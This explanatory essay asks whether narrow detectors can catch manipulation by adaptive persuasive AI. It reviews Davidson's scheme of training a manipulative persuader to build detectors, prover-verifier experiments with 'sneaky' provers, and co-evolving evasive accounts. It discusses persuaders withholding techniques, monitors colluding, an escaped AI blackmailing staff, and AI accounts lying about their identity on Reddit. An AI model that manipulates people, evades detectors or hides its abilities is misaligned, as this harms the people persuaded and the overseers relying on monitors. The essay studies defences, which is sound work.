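# Can narrow detectors reliably identify manipulation by adaptive persuasive AI?

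## Persuasion, manipulation and what a detector does

Manipulation detectors are AI models that check text for known manipulation techniques, such as invented urgency or a false claim of authority. One proposed use is to have a detector check the messages that a larger AI system, the persuader, sends to a customer or a voter. A narrow detector covers one technique or a short list of them. The persuader may be far more capable than the detector. It may also be adaptive, meaning that it chooses its methods, or its developers train it, in response to what the detector flags. Whether narrow detectors stay reliable under those conditions is unsettled.

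An invented case illustrates the task. A woman tells her phone company's AI assistant that her husband died last month and she wants to close his line. In one version, the assistant says it is sorry and explains that closing the line will delete his voicemail greeting. It adds that she can download the recording first from her account page, or keep the number for £5 a month if she would rather wait. In the other version, it replies: "I'm so sorry. His voice is still on that line, and once you close it he's gone for good. Most widows tell us they regret doing this so soon. Shall I keep him safe for you, for just £5 a month?"

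Both replies offer sympathy, mention the greeting and sell the same plan, so a detector cannot rely on sad words or the presence of a sales pitch. Checking for false statements would not help much either, since closing the line really would delete the greeting. The plain reply gives her things to weigh, including a free way to keep the recording, while the pressing reply leaves out the download and makes paying £5 a month feel like loyalty to a dead man. A detector would have to recognise that the pressing reply uses her grief in place of a reason. The line about regretful widows is a separate problem because it appeals to what other people supposedly feel, and only the company's records could show whether it is true. The company may also have told the assistant to keep customers on paid plans, an aim the woman cannot see.

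### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning instead of giving reasons the person can weigh. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, similarly divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. It treats deception, which means instilling a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

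Definitions of persuasion vary. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something quite different. The choice of label matters little, as long as readers remember that an experiment can show that an AI system is persuasive without showing that it manipulates anyone.

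A person can be manipulated without being lied to. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a speaker can play on someone's emotions to get them to act without giving them any false belief. True statements can also mislead. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) imagine a speaker who wants to keep someone off a plane and tells them, accurately, about recent crashes. A fact-checking system would pass that message and most of what the phone company's assistant wrote to the widow.

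Legitimate persuasion and manipulation can also occur in the same conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body. A single label for the whole conversation would miss one or the other, which is one practical argument for detectors that look for particular techniques.

### What a text classifier can observe

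Carroll and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions of manipulation and found that they were based on four aspects: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each is hard to establish, especially for a detector whose only input is text.

An AI system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing the training set-up as a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what, and checking for a path from the system's actions to its reward through the person's behaviour or state of mind. If the phone company rewarded its assistant for every retained subscription, such a path runs through the widow's decision. Reading the message would not reveal this. Finding an incentive also doesn't show that the system manipulates, because it may not act on the incentive, and a system without one may still manipulate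 by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

Carroll and colleagues define a system as having intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This definition assumes nothing about whether the system has an inner life. Their tests include checking whether the system had other actions available and whether the one it took was at least as good, judged by its own objective and model of the world. Nobody can directly read a language model's objective or its model of the world.

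Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and accepts it, and from coercion, where the person knows about it but does not accept it. Measuring awareness means asking the person, who may misunderstand how the system works or may say yes just because somebody asked.

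One objection to relying on covertness at all is that guilt trips and other emotional manipulation can work in the open. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) make this point in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, though they accept covertness as a good proxy for manipulation. The widow may see what the assistant is doing and pay anyway. El-Sayed and colleagues allow for such cases. Following the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby, they distinguish influence that bypasses reason, outside the person's awareness, from influence that counters reason by stirring up feelings the person is aware of. Their account seems more useful for customer service, where much of the pressure is in plain view.

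Finally, judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would on balance have been better off without it. The reply alone doesn't show whether the widow was harmed, because she might cancel after a month and resent the £5, or keep the line for years and be glad of it.

So a text classifier observes none of the four directly. It can observe the method, or at least the traces a method leaves in wording, and a second distinction from El-Sayed and colleagues explains why that might be enough. They separate outcome harms, which come from what persuasion leads to, from process harms, which come from the manipulation itself and damage a person's autonomy even when things turn out well. Manipulation always causes process harm. Rational persuasion causes none, but it can cause outcome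 harm, as when an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat better and the person develops an eating disorder.

El-Sayed and colleagues recommend working on process harms, partly because outcomes depend so heavily on the individual. Advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. They then list the mechanisms by which AI systems persuade, in six groups:

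- trust and rapport, for example through flattery
- anthropomorphism, meaning features that make the system seem human
- personalisation
- deception and lack of transparency, including fake expertise
- manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating and threats
- changes to how choices appear, such as anchoring and cherry-picking

They rank deception and the manipulative strategies as riskiest and personalisation as least risky, and they present the list as an incomplete starting point.

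Narrow detectors fit naturally with such a list. A fearmongering detector doesn't need information about the persuader's training or the reader's finances, only about what fearmongering tends to look like. But some items on the list are harder to see in the text than others. A threat usually appears in the text, while cherry-picking consists of what the persuader left out. Recognising fake expertise requires knowing something about the speaker.

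### How a narrow detector works

To build a narrow detector, a developer gathers messages and has people label each one according to whether it uses the technique in question. The developer then trains an existing language model on the labeled messages, a step known as fine-tuning. The model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the error between the score and the label. A common penalty for error is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct answer. If a message does use the technique, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3, so confident mistakes cause most of the correction.

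The trained model gives each message a score, and someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.7, above which a message is flagged. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. Training can't settle where to set it, because that depends on which error does more damage where the detector is used.

Detectors need only modest amounts of data. El-Sayed and colleagues put the usual range at 100 to 10,000 labelled examples and cite one method that did very well with 80, although most of this work concerned older targets such as hate speech and insults. Jigsaw, a Google unit known for software that scores online comments for toxicity, has fine-tuned language models to recognise fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation, which means setting an "us" against a "them". El-Sayed and colleagues take Jigsaw's work as evidence that identifying manipulation in AI output is technically feasible.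 That leaves open how often such detectors err on text from a persuader trying to evade them.

The main alternative is an LLM judge, a general language model that is prompted, usually without special training, to decide whether a text is manipulative. The developer writes a definition into the prompt, perhaps with a few examples. This makes the judge flexible, because the developer can cover a new technique by adding a sentence or two instead of building a new dataset. A judge given the whole conversation and the company's policies could in principle detect that the assistant never mentioned the free download. However, an LLM judge tends to cost more to run, and its verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt. El-Sayed and colleagues add that people have found ways to exploit safety classifiers built by prompting, and they call such classifiers a "feeble defence" against a determined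 opponent.

A narrow detector is cheaper and more predictable, but it doesn't detect techniques outside its training. In the pressing reply to the widow, a guilt detector might flag "he's gone for good" and a social pressure detector might flag "most widows". A false authority detector should return nothing, because the reply doesn't use that technique.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 messages, of which 50 are manipulative, with these invented results:

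| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of examined messages that are manipulative, here 5%. Recall is the share of manipulative messages that the detector catches, 40 out of 50 or 80%, which leaves a miss rate of 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, 38 out of 950 or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are manipulative, 40 out of 78 or 51%, so nearly half the flags are false even though the detector clears 96% of harmless messages.

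Accuracy would hide this. The detector classifies 952 of 1,000 messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 950 right. One common remedy is the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Here it is about 0.63. F1 does not count the 912 harmless messages that the detector correctly let through.

Precision also moves with prevalence, even if the detector itself does not change. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for prevalence:

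precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If only 5 messages in 1,000 were manipulative, the same detector would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 40 others, so its precision would drop from 51% to 9%. A precision or F1 figure from a test set that is half manipulative is therefore a poor guide to how the detector would perform on a customer-service line where manipulation is rare.

AUROC, which cannot be read from the table, measures how well a detector's scores rank messages before anyone picks a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulative message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking. With 50 manipulative and 950 harmless messages, there are 47,500 possible pairs of one manipulative and one harmless message, and an AUROC of 95% means that the detector ranks 45,125 of them correctly. Prevalence does not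 affect AUROC, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a high value can lead a reviewer to expect too few false alarms.

### How persuasive current systems are

How much a missed message matters depends on what the persuader can achieve with it. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. The team, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and two other universities, ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered each experiment, meaning they filed its design before collecting any data.

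In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader for around 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. No individual debater or lay persuader did better than the AI average by more than chance would explain.

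In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. The AI system increased it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the humans could match the AI under other conditions. They gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them and for seeing what it would have written in their place. These debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, instead of its usual 294 words in under a second. This reduced the gap to 0.0 points, with a margin of under two points either way.

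Slowing the AI cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. A detector that looks for techniques such as guilt or urgency would presumably find little to flag in a fast stream of factual claims, some of them wrong. However, the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by supplying information, so the experiments do not show which methods it would choose on its own.

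The effects also faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect on either.

There are now many laboratory results of this kind. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on two years of studies with more than 80,000 participants. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an October article for the research organisation Forethought, judges that AI's lead probably does not yet hold outside the laboratory. Linch puts AI persuasion in the broad sense somewhere between the median person and the median professional, gives more weight to its apparent scarcity in the world than to contrived experiments, and doubts that gifts of a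 few pence reveal much about ordinary donations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world.

Some of Linch's evidence points the other way. Researchers in Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the accounts appear to have been more persuasive than about 98% of human users. They achieved this partly by lying about who was writing, in one case posing as a trauma counsellor. Approved experiments rarely allow this much deception, so laboratory figures may understate how persuasive an AI system can be when it is free to manipulate.

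## The case that detectors can keep ahead of persuaders

Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* makes the most developed argument that detectors can stay ahead. Davidson, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, drafted it in October 2022 and later posted it on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He credits many of the ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman. Davidson suggests that developers train an AI system to manipulate people under controlled conditions, find out which techniques it uses, and build detectors for those techniques before they release any similar system. This resembles the way security engineers attack their own software to find and fix its weaknesses, except that here the weaknesses are in people.

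### How the scheme works

1. Developers train a persuader to convince people of claims whose truth the developers already know, some true and some false. It earns a reward whenever a person ends up believing the claim, so it will manipulate if manipulation works.
2. An analyser, which is another AI model, goes through the conversations and describes the persuader's techniques in terms that people can check.
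3. Developers train narrow detectors to recognise those techniques.
4. They train the persuader again, this time on people who can see the detectors' flags. The old techniques now work less well, which pushes the persuader towards new ones.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until nothing new appears.

Suppose the persuader is arguing for the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It tells a participant that every astronaut who has been to the Moon reports seeing the wall. The analyser describes this technique as claiming that unnamed experts all agree, and the developers train a detector for it. In the next round, the detector flags every attempt, and participants stop falling for it. After more training, the persuader instead points out that the wall is over 20,000 kilometres long, about six times the width of the Moon. The figures are right, but the wall is only a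 few metres wide, so its length doesn't make it visible. The analyser can now describe a second technique, which is citing an impressive but irrelevant number.

An appendix to the proposal sketches how a team could start. The team would collect 500 true and 500 false claims, none of them obvious, with ten written arguments for each. An AI model would compare the two sets of arguments and list features that are more common in those for false claims. The detector would learn to spot these features before the persuader began practising on people. After every 100 conversations, the team would look for new features and retrain the detector.

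Davidson requires the analyser to describe each technique clearly enough that a person, given time and some help from narrow AI tools, can decide whether a text contains it. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because people can often confirm a trick they would never have spotted alone. He also prefers to reward the analyser when people find its reasoning and evidence good, not only when the techniques it suggests turn out to manipulate someone. He thinks this is probably safer.

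The choice of claims and participants matters a great deal. In the easy version, online crowdworkers judge fixed claims about science or history. This should reveal general tricks but may miss those that arise only in a particular job. In the harder version, the people who oversee AI systems judge claims like those the systems make in actual use, such as why a piece of code looks the way it does. Ideally, they do this during normal work, without realising that deception is more likely than usual.

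The detectors could monitor a chatbot's conversations with customers or warn a person judging a debate between two AI systems. Developers could also use them in training, by giving a system less reward when it uses a flagged technique.

### Why the deployed detector should be ahead

For each new generation of models, the developers would train one version to manipulate and keep it in the test environment. They would release another version without that training, alongside detectors that have learned from the manipulative one. If the released version manipulates, it will probably use techniques that the manipulative version has already produced under much stronger pressure to find whatever works. Davidson describes the detectors as "one step ahead", since they have learned the new techniques and the released version has not. Repeating the process for every generation is meant to preserve this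 lead as models improve.

He concedes one exception. The released system might improvise a technique that its twin never produced, even while developers were training the twin to manipulate. No detector would have encountered that technique before.

A determined search should find more than a system stumbles on. But a popular assistant holds millions of conversations, including on subjects that no test covered, and Davidson's remedy of testing regularly in a wide range of circumstances can only narrow that gap. The argument also assumes that nobody has trained the released system to manipulate, and a company could do so without meaning to. If the phone company in the earlier example rewards its assistant for every customer who stays, the assistant is practising persuasion on real people every day. The detectors' lead then depends on whether the laboratory search was more thorough than the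 company's training.

A second line of defence is to train the released system against the detectors, so that it avoids manipulation and has little skill at it. Davidson imagines an AI system that escapes from a laboratory and tries to blackmail staff elsewhere into giving it computing power. He argues that this training would make the system reluctant to blackmail anyone and bad at it. He adds that the training does not help if the escaped system is the one developers trained to manipulate.

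### What a flag is worth

A detector could also tell people how much suspicion a technique deserves. Researchers can count how often the persuader uses the technique when it argues for false claims, and how often when it argues for true ones. The rate for false claims divided by the rate for true claims is the likelihood ratio, and it changes the odds that a claim is false in a simple way:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

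Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a claim is false, and a detector then flags a technique that is three times as common in arguments for false claims as in arguments for true ones. Among 1,000 such claims, 100 are false and 900 are true. If the technique appears in 30% of the arguments for false claims and 10% of those for true ones, it appears with 30 false claims and 90 true ones. The chance that the flagged claim is false is therefore 30 out of 120, or 25%.

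The claim is still probably true after the flag, but the reader has a reason to look harder, which may be all an overseer with limited time needs. If the detector flagged a second technique with the same ratio, the odds would become 9 to 9, or 50%, but only if the two techniques occur independently. Techniques that tend to appear together, such as invented urgency and fearmongering, would raise the odds less. A ratio from one setting may also be wrong in another, so Davidson wants people to check that a random sample of the past cases behind each figure resembles the present one.

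These ratios measure falsehood, and manipulation often uses true statements. Most of what the phone company's assistant told the widow was accurate. A guilt detector could still flag the message, but she could not use a ratio based on true and false claims about history to judge how much that flag should worry her.

### Where repeated training might end

If the persuader and the detectors keep adjusting to each other, they might reach an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Davidson argues that in this state the persuader would mostly argue honestly when the position it is defending is true.

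The argument depends on the difference between symmetric and asymmetric techniques. Symmetric techniques persuade people of falsehoods almost as well as of truths. An appeal to what unnamed astronauts saw is symmetric, because anyone can attach it to any claim. Asymmetric techniques, such as a calculation the reader can check, work much better for truths. From the Moon, the human eye can only make out things more than roughly 100 kilometres across, and the Great Wall of China is a few metres wide, so nobody could see it. A persuader arguing that the wall is visible has to put a mistake somewhere in the calculation, and a careful reader may find it.

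The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose the persuader sometimes uses asymmetric techniques. They are good evidence that a claim is true, so a detector that learns to recognise them will give people better advice.
2. People who see that advice become readier to believe claims that come with asymmetric techniques. The persuader therefore earns more reward by using them wherever it can, which is mostly when the claim is true.
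3. Symmetric techniques go the other way. The detector learns to treat them as a warning, people become more sceptical when they see one, and the persuader earns less by using them.
4. When the claim is true, training therefore moves the persuader towards asymmetric techniques, and the detector gets steadily better at recognising them.
5. When the claim is false, genuine asymmetric techniques are of little use to the persuader. Its best remaining option is an argument that looks asymmetric and isn't.

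Davidson argues that a persuader has no incentive to hold back its best honest arguments, even though doing so would keep the detector from learning what honest argument looks like and make lying easier later. Developers reward the persuader for each conversation separately, so holding back would reduce its reward now and bring it nothing. This assumes that the persuader's behaviour follows its reward, and Davidson sets aside systems that consistently give up reward for some other end.

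The fifth step leaves open whether detectors can get better at spotting arguments that only look asymmetric as fast as persuaders get better at producing them. In the Moon example, the persuader could give the same calculation with the wall's length in place of its width: the eye can make out anything over 100 kilometres, the wall is 20,000 kilometres long, so it must be visible. This has the form of a checkable argument, and a detector that has learned that form would count it in the claim's favour. People might then trust the claim more than if they had no detector.

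### Experiments with a similar loop

The closest experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), comes from OpenAI and uses school mathematics. The researchers trained a large model, the prover, to write worked solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether each was correct. The prover earned reward when the verifier accepted a correct solution written under a "helpful" prompt or a wrong solution written under a "sneaky" prompt. In each round, the researchers trained a verifier on solutions from earlier provers and then trained a prover against it.

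The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers tested them by training separate attackers in three ways, each for up to 8,000 steps. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the attacks worked after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fourth round. This is good evidence that a small model can resist being fooled by a far larger one when it is trained on that model's attempts to fool it.

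Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover of the same size can more easily reproduce the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that they had chosen poor training settings for these sizes.

The solutions changed much as Davidson's argument predicts. Helpful solutions became easier to check, and people with 45 seconds per solution judged them faster and more accurately in later rounds. Sneaky solutions became subtler, going from several obvious blunders to what might be a single slip, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of the later sneaky solutions, although the researchers warn that this part of the study was a pilot with design flaws. So the race in Davidson's fifth step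 does take place, and in this case the verifier became harder to fool even as the attacks improved.

The result weakened when the researchers changed the reward to prioritize being correct, or incorrect for sneaky solutions, over being convincing. Attackers then did not take consistently longer to succeed from one round to the next. The researchers suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, which gave the verifier an easy clue unrelated to correctness. A manipulation detector could likewise learn one persuader's style instead of its techniques.

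*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analysed several versions of these games and found good equilibria when both sides move at once or when the verifier commits to its strategy first. For the verifier-first version, Kirchner and colleagues proved that the two sides are in equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover always gives correct answers that the verifier accepts and no prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong one. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a similar result for a set-up in which one model finds the answer and another rewrites it for checking. A verifier in such an equilibrium would not need to keep its methods secret, because even a prover that knew them could not get a wrong answer accepted. However, Kirchner and colleagues' proof concerns idealised provers, and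 no theorem guarantees that training real neural networks will reach such an equilibrium.

School mathematics has an answer key and little room for flattery or guilt. A more recent experiment is closer to real influence, although it studies how accounts behave, not conversation. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) built simulated social media accounts from the records of state-backed campaigns on Twitter. Each account chose the emotion of its next post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, and a separate language model wrote the text. The researchers trained accounts and detectors against each other in turn, rewarding some accounts for evading detection, some for attracting engagement and some for both. They then trained a single detector on all the resulting accounts, from the easiest to catch to the hardest.

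A detector trained only on the archived campaigns missed 43% of the adaptive accounts. The new detector missed 15% and had a slightly lower false positive rate, at 10% against 12%. It had trained on accounts of that kind, so the researchers also froze it and trained new accounts to evade it. It missed between 18% and 23% of these, so it still caught most of them, at least over the 100 rounds of training they received.

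Detectors needed to train against varied opponents. One that trained only against accounts that had started as plain copies of real campaigns reached an F1 of 0.75 on such accounts, but only 0.31 on accounts that had practised evasion beforehand, which is worse than guessing. The detector that trained on the full range scored 0.83 and 0.78 respectively. A developer who followed Davidson's scheme with only one persuader might therefore stop seeing anything new and still have a detector that fails against a persuader with a different history.

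Tian and Rizoiu also provide evidence on how much effectiveness a persuader loses by evading detection. Davidson expects a system that avoids flagged techniques to fall back on less effective ones. In line with this, accounts trained only for engagement became easier to catch, because they took up the rapid, emotional retweeting that had exposed real campaigns. However, accounts that had first trained to evade detection could then pursue both aims with little loss. They kept 29 of the 32 percentage points by which evasion had improved their survival, and their predicted engagement still rose. They did this with only three choices to make per post, far fewer than a persuader has in conversation.

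### Why narrow detectors

Davidson prefers to use mostly small detectors with one job each, rather than a single powerful AI system that detects every kind of manipulation. This is partly because small detectors need so little computing power that they can run on everything a chatbot writes. People can also check samples of their output. For example, if a detector only reports whether a text cites unnamed experts, a person can confirm or reject its result by reading the text.

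Davidson's other reason is that a capable AI system monitoring another might collude with it against the people relying on them, for example by staying silent about manipulation it has recognised. He regards this as a serious weakness of AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge. A detector that scores one message for one technique, and does no long-term planning, has little scope to collude. The scheme also divides the work among several models, none of which needs to understand the whole process.

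These advantages weaken as the techniques become subtler. Spotting an appeal to emotion takes little more than pattern matching, but it may take a very capable model to notice that an argument uses the word "important" in two slightly different senses, so that its conclusion does not follow. Narrow detectors were supposed to avoid the need for such a model. Davidson suggests using a mixture of simple and advanced detectors. He also considers detectors that rely on patterns people cannot understand, perhaps including patterns in the persuader's internal workings. These might catch manipulation that would otherwise go unnoticed, but people could not check whether they still worked properly in a new setting.

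### The limits Davidson accepts

Davidson guesses that the scheme might let people supervise systems trained with 100 times more computing power than they otherwise could, but he doubts it would work on superintelligent AIs, which he calls "IQ 400 AIs". Those AIs might use some techniques that humans can't understand, and the scheme works less well for those techniques. He still thinks a temporary gain would be useful, because people could use the systems they can supervise to look for a more lasting solution.

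Some deception is specific to its subject and involves no general technique that a detector could learn. If an AI system recommends code in a new programming language and hides a security flaw in it, the deception lies in the code, and a detector trained on persuasion about history will not help. Davidson also accepts that searching text for techniques would miss manipulation by omission. One commenter on his post asks what the scheme could do in philosophy, where there is no agreed list of true and false claims.

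A more awkward problem is that a misaligned persuader might detect that its manipulation is helping people build defences, and deliberately withhold its best techniques. Davidson considers this especially risky with superhuman systems. It would also undermine the scheme's stopping rule. Developers stop when nothing new appears, but they cannot tell a persuader that is holding back from one that has no new techniques left.

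The experiments would also be slow and expensive, because they need human participants, who take time to recruit and persuade. Davidson's loop would need new conversations in every round. The most useful participants would be staff at AI companies, whose time is expensive. A cautious company with a three-month lead over its rivals might not finish before the lead ran out, unless it had already made the experiments routine.

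Davidson thinks the scheme's benefits could be fairly large if developers carry it out well, or could be very small, and that only experiments would show which.

### The danger of the research itself

One commenter on the posted version objects that the research would be dangerous if it succeeded. Criminals, autocrats and advertisers would also want techniques that reliably work on people and that ordinary people could use. The commenter struggles to think of anyone who could be trusted with them. Teaching the public to resist the techniques would probably mean revealing them, and they would remain dangerous until everyone had the training or protective software. The commenter compares the project to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and suggests that the best use of the results might be to burn them after noting how hard they were to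 obtain.

Davidson himself calls the scheme "gain of function". In his draft, he acknowledges that the research could do harm if powerful techniques leaked before defences were in place, but does not explain how to prevent a leak or how long the defences would take to reach everyone.

Other comments on the post weaken the objection somewhat. One commenter points out that humans have probably spent much of their evolution both deceiving each other and learning to resist deception. Any trick that most people are helpless against may therefore take superhuman ability to perform, in which case a criminal could not use it just by reading about it, but could still ask a capable AI system to perform it. Another commenter notes that mass deception is useful enough that somebody may develop the techniques anyway. On that view, the question is whether the research would produce techniques that would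 not otherwise exist, and whether people would be better off knowing about them.

Secrecy also affects how well the detectors work, because their advantage depends on the released systems not having learned the techniques. Later models may learn them from any training course for overseers or any published list. A developer could keep the list private and release only the detectors, but then nobody outside the company could check which techniques the detectors cover.

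## The case that detectors cannot be relied on

Sceptics have made the case against relying on detectors in pieces, across philosophy papers, detection experiments and online discussions. Fitted together, it has five premises:

1. A message is manipulative because of its aim and its effect, not because of any fixed wording.
2. Nobody has specified what manipulation-free advice looks like, so the class of harmless messages is undefined.
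3. The set of manipulation techniques is open.
4. The persuader can choose its method after the developers have fixed the detector.
5. A detector weaker than the persuader may not understand what it is reading.

If all five are true, people learn very little when a detector fails to flag a message from a capable, adaptive persuader. At least one effective method will be missing from the detector's list, the persuader can search for it, and the detector may be unable to interpret the message. Flags would still be useful, because a reader can check them whatever else the persuader is doing.

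### Wording, open lists and moving last

The claim about aim and effect comes from definitions of manipulation. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, counts an AI system's statement as manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, when well informed and with time to think). Because this test doesn't consider wording, a detector that relies only on wording must sometimes be wrong. It could still be right most of the time if manipulative statements tend to be worded differently from other statements.

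People who list manipulation techniques tend to admit that their lists are incomplete. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, say this of their own ten categories of covert influence. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, lists some methods that are hard to imagine a detector targeting, such as gathering only true facts but choosing which ones to gather to suit a desired result, or changing what a person pays attention to. A detector built from an incomplete list will miss some manipulation. But if persuaders mostly use a few dozen familiar techniques, a detector that covers those would still catch most of it.

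A persuader that chooses its method after the detector is in place benefits only if the detector doesn't cover every effective method, or misses some that it is supposed to cover. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, for example, the frozen detector still caught most of the accounts that had trained to evade it.

### No agreed picture of harmless advice

A narrow detector learns from messages labelled manipulative or harmless, and someone has to decide which ones count as harmless. Davidson compares his scheme to finding flaws in software. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, points out that such comparisons are limited because software has an intended function and human thinking does not. A program that shows a stranger other people's passwords is not doing its job. But when a man buys a more expensive coffin after the undertaker asks what his mother would have wanted, there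 is no specification for judging whether his mind has malfunctioned.

The same sentence can also be manipulative in one conversation and not in another. Suppose the phone company's assistant tells the widow, "There's no rush. Take all the time you need." In one conversation, she has asked whether she must decide today what to do with her husband's line, and the company has stopped charging for it while she thinks. The sentence is sympathetic and gives her useful information. In another conversation, she has said she can't afford the bill and has twice asked to close the line, which costs £30 a month, with the next charge due tomorrow. Here the sentence encourages her to delay something she has already decided to do, and the delay costs her £30.

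A detector that reads only that sentence must give it the same score in both conversations, so it gets one of them wrong. More training would not help. If the sentence is used as pressure one time in ten, the score that minimises the training penalty is 0.1, and a detector with a threshold of 0.7 will never flag it.

Giving the detector the whole conversation would fix this pair of cases, but not every case. Suppose the line costs £5 a month and the widow is undecided. She says that she wants to move on, but also that she finds it comforting to know the number still works. Some people would call the sentence kind, because she might regret acting quickly. Others would say that an assistant shouldn't encourage her to wait when its company earns £5 for each month she does. Both groups can read the same conversation and agree on every fact but still label it differently, because they have no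 shared standard for what counts as manipulation.

Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other. On that view, even labels that everyone agrees on may be too lenient to train a detector on, because most people's sense of acceptable sales talk comes from dealing with human sellers.

Developers could instead model what honest people normally say and flag whatever falls outside it. A participant in an online discussion of AI persuasion found such a filter troubling. People change their minds for good reasons, sometimes in directions nobody predicted, and the filter would treat an unexpected change as a sign of manipulation. People might then keep unusual conclusions to themselves to avoid looking manipulated. Badly designed filters would also be hard for people to improve together, because any proposal for a better one might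 itself look like an attack.

Without a definition of manipulation, nobody can state a general manipulation detector's false positive rate with much confidence, because two careful labellers may disagree about which messages are harmless. Narrow detectors partly avoid this problem because their labellers answer a smaller question. For example, whether a message claims a medical qualification that the speaker doesn't have is a matter of fact. Guilt is harder to label, because "Your brother misses you" may be a guilt trip or just news, and to choose between them a labeller must again decide what counts as fair influence.

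### When the detector knows less than the persuader

Suppose an AI adviser recommends a scanner to a hospital and correctly says that it broke down least often in independent tests. The tests lasted six months, but the part that usually fails lasts about two years. The message is calm, accurate and sourced, so a detector would need information about the part's lifespan to recognise it as misleading. More generally, judging whether someone has been manipulated into a belief involves judging whether the reasons given support it, which requires about as much knowledge of the subject as the persuader has.

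Another participant in the same online discussion starts from a similar idea, that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Suppose the persuader drafts many messages and sends the one it predicts will work best. A defender of equal ability would make the same prediction. If both expect the message to raise the reader's confidence by 15 points more than the evidence warrants, the defender can tell the reader to subtract 15 points, which cancels the gain the persuader predicted. But this argument requires the defender to be as capable as the persuader, and a narrow detector is normally much weaker.

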